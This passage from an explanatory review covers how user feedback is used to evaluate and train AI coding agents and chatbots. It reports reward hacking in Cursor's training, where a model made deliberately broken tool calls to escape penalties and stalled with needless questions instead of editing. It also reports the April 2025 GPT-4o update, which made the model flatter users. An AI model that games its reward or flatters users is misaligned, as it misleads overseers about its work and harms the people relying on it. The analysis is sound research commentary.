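One alternative is whether developers merged the pull request that contained the agent's code. This is a coarse measure, because several segments can contribute to one request, and the user may have repaired the agent's work before the merge. Code survival is finer:

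survival = (the segment's lines that remain in the final merged version) / (all lines the segment added or changed).

Suppose the date-parsing agent changed 10 lines to repair the test, 30 to rename the function and 2 to install the package. If the user reverses only the rename before merging, 12 of the 42 changed lines survive, or 29%. The record of which lines disappeared is more useful here than the percentage, because it points to the rename. If a user who minded the rename would reverse only that change half the time, and a user with any other objection would do so 5% of the time, seeing the reversal raises the probability that the user objected to the rename from 0.25 to 0.77.

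Survival does not measure the other objections on the list that leave the code unchanged. A user who hated the push, the summary or the wait might still keep every line. Survival would then be 100%, and the critic would learn that the episode was a success.

### The OpenHands critic

Even these labels are scarce. Of 151,837 segments, only 4% had a survival label and 6% a merge label. Wang and colleagues therefore had a language model mark the 24 features in every segment. Thirteen features describe faults in the agent's behaviour, two describe failures of the surrounding system, and nine describe the user's next message, including its overall tone. They trained the critic to predict the features on all segments and the outcome on the few segments where it was known.

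The table gives the critic's score on new segments from real use. Guessing would score 0.5, and a critic that always ranked successful segments above unsuccessful ones would score 1.

| Training data | Predicting merges | Predicting survival |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark episodes only | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| With real outcomes | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| With real outcomes and the 24 features | 0.58 | 0.69 |

A critic trained only on benchmark episodes predicted what happened to real work no better than chance. This is a reason for caution about the benchmarks and training studies in earlier sections, because nearly all of them measure success with automatic tests.

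The scores of 0.69 and 0.58 are fairly weak evidence for Wang and colleagues' conclusion that survival is a better label than merging. Without the 24 features, the two labels did about equally well, and the two critics were predicting different things. The score of 0.69 also depended on counting a segment as successful only if all of its code survived. When only half had to survive, the score fell to 0.54.

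The features were less closely tied to success in real use than on benchmarks. On benchmarks, success rates were 15 to 21 points lower when there were faults such as incomplete work or too little testing. In real use, one of the clearest signs of failure was the user asking the agent to remove or reverse something. Success rates were 13 points lower in those cases when success was measured by whether the code survived, which is unsurprising because code is usually removed when a user asks for that.

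### Guessing the reason from behaviour

When a user doesn't state a complaint, a system can try to infer it from the next message. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 107 ChatGPT conversations in which the users themselves had marked the answers that dissatisfied them. Of the 824 user messages, 17.8% came right after such an answer. Guessing would score 17.8% on this test and perfect detection would score 100%. The best method scored 33.2%.

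The next message added surprisingly little. The same type of model scored 33.1% when given only the user's message and 32.0% when given only ChatGPT's answer. GPT-5.1, a larger model, scored higher with the user's message (25.9% against 20.3%), but both of its scores were lower than the first model's. The dataset is small, so the ranking of methods is uncertain.

Short complaints were often hard to recognize on their own. One person asked for an Instagram profile text for a watch shop, got an answer and replied only "SHORTER". A person reading the exchange can tell that the answer was too long. Some of the methods Saito and colleagues tested caught more of these complaints when they could compare the message with the user's previous one.

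Detecting that a user is unhappy is easier than finding out why. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, the search study in which people ticked reasons for their scores, is the most direct test of inferring those reasons. Its system was given the search, the AI-written overview and a record of what the user viewed, clicked and searched for next. In 50.2% of 1,318 test cases, it inferred at least one reason that the user had ticked.

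The two sets of reasons overlapped by only 19% on average, measured as the number of reasons in both sets divided by the number in either. For example, if the user ticked "Too Verbose" and the system inferred that and two others, the overlap would be one third. The system could name a reason for each of about four actions per search, so requiring only one match is a lenient standard.

The task was harder than explaining a thumbs-down in one way, because the test included satisfied users, who chose from a separate list of good points, and the system wasn't told who was satisfied. Knowing that the user had clicked thumbs-down would have ruled out half of the possible answers. But a search overview is only a few paragraphs long, and users chose their reasons from a fixed list. A system that is right about half the time under those conditions would probably do worse on a 40-step episode with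 no list.

Behaviour may be more useful for choosing which episodes to review. In *Signals*, Chen, Hafeez and Paracha (2026) searched agent episodes for easily detected signs of trouble or success, such as a user rephrasing a request, an agent repeating the same call, or thanks at the end. Three experts judged 82% of the episodes chosen this way to contain something a developer could learn from, compared with 54% of episodes chosen at random. Among successful episodes, the figures were 67% and 41%.

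That test used language models to simulate the users, and the experts agreed with one another only moderately. A product could still use the idea to decide which users to ask about their ratings. For example, if a thumbs-down follows an episode with three reversals and a repeated request, asking the user a short question is likely to be worth the interruption.

### Training on what users say next

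OpenClaw-RL, described earlier, turned simulated users' replies into hints, but real users' messages are messier. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled the user messages in 109 chatbot conversations and found that more than half of the later messages contained feedback, nearly all of it negative. Praise may not indicate quality, since many of the praised answers in one of their two collections came from chatbots that users had persuaded to ignore their safety rules.

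They then tested whether complaints could improve a model. For each of 20,000 answers that had drawn a complaint, GPT-4o-mini wrote a better one, either with or without seeing the complaint. Two small models trained on the new answers. These are the results for conversations from WildChat, a collection of everyday chatbot use:

| Model and benchmark | Before training | New answers written without the complaint | New answers written with it |
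|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, MT-Bench | 6.09 | 6.38 | 6.86 |
| Mistral-7B, MT-Bench | 3.09 | 5.77 | 6.32 |
| Vicuna-7B, WildBench | 26.0 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral-7B, WildBench | −19.0 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

The fair comparison is between the last two columns, because a stronger model wrote the answers in both. The complaints helped on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions, but hurt on WildBench, whose requests are longer and more complex. Vicuna ended up worse on WildBench than before training. With conversations from the other collection, the gain on MT-Bench was small for one model and absent for the other.

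Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already spell out what the user wants. A model trained to satisfy wishes that people expressed only later may learn to add things nobody asked for. If so, it over-generalizes from cases such as a person who asked for a plot and later wanted its axis labelled, and it departs from other people's precise instructions. Noise could also be to blame, because their automatic detector made many errors in a harder test. Only 61% of the messages it flagged were really feedback, and it missed nearly two thirds of the actual feedback.

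Keeping each user's corrections separate would avoid imposing one person's wishes on everyone. Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026), in *UPSHIFT*, do this without retraining the model. They regard a single correction as ambiguous, since it may concern only the task at hand, and average over a user's sessions:

v = (1/n) · Σ (h_after − h_before).

Here n is the number of sessions, and h_before and h_after are the model's internal activations for its first answer and for a later answer that takes the user's feedback into account. Differences between sessions tend to cancel out in v, leaving what the user repeatedly asks for. When the user asks something new, the system adds a multiple of v to the model's activations.

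With 40 simulated users, the best version raised a small model's rating enough that the model won about 80% of direct comparisons with its unmodified version. Nobody has reported results with real users. A thumbs-down without a comment also provides nothing to average, because there is no second answer.

### Cursor's real-time training

Cursor, which used single-turn hints to train its coding model, also trains it on what users do. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor releases a version of the model, collects billions of tokens of interactions, converts users' responses into rewards and adjusts the model. It then tests the new version and releases it if the results are good.

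The company checked the method with an A/B test, in which some users get one version of a product and others get another. With the newly trained model, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The model also responded 10.3% faster.

If Cursor assigned users to the two versions at random, this is good evidence that the new model caused the changes, but it doesn't show which of the model's new behaviors caused them. For example, some users may have complained less because they waited less. The company gives no sample sizes or margins of error, so readers can't judge how certain these small improvements are.

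The same post describes two training failures. In one, Cursor initially threw out examples in which the model had called a tool incorrectly. The model learned to make a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail, so it never received a penalty for failing them. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as bad examples.

The other problem was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the model's edits, so the model could never be penalized for code it didn't write. It began to put off risky edits by asking the user questions. Asking is often the right choice, but nothing in the reward function discouraged unnecessary questions, and the model made fewer and fewer edits. Cursor noticed the decline and changed the reward function.

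A measure can improve while the product gets worse. Suppose that 80 of an agent's 100 edits stay in the code, including 10 of 20 risky ones. If the agent asks a question instead of making each risky edit, it makes only 80 edits, and 70 of them stay. The survival rate rises from 80% to 87.5%, but the user loses 10 useful edits.

Jackson and colleagues identified a specific gap in the reward that favoured the behaviour, which is fairly convincing evidence that the gap caused the decline in editing. A comparison between two models that differed only in that part of the reward would strengthen this evidence. Neither account shows that the system can work out one user's reason for one complaint. The company notes that the signal is noisy and needs large batches, so training reflects what many users tend to dislike.

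Most Cursor users currently respond to a suggested edit within an hour. As agents take on longer jobs, the company expects feedback to become rarer but clearer, because users will be judging a complete result. It may well be easier to tell from this feedback whether users are satisfied, but it will be harder to tell why.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

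According to that account, the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI considers such ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift.

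An illustrative calculation shows how this could happen even if the main reward still prefers honesty. Suppose it gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the reward based on thumbs gives them 0.5 and 0.8. If training adds the thumbs reward with weight λ, the flattering answer wins when

0.6 + 0.8λ > 0.8 + 0.5λ,

that is, when λ is more than about 0.67. Below that weight, the ratings do no visible harm. A change elsewhere that weakens the main reward lowers the threshold, so two changes that each look safe can cause trouble together.

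OpenAI's tests before the release didn't prevent this. Its automatic evaluations looked good, and users who tried the new model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model anyway. The A/B tests may have accurately measured what users liked, but they relied on the same kind of approval as the new reward, so they could not reveal that users were rewarding answers that were bad for them.

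The timing strongly suggests that the update as a whole made the model more sycophantic, but it doesn't show how much of the effect came from the thumbs ratings. The same update also changed how OpenAI used memory and newer data, and the company thinks each of these changes may have contributed. To measure the effect of the ratings, OpenAI would have to train the model with and without them, changing nothing else, and compare how often each version flattered users.
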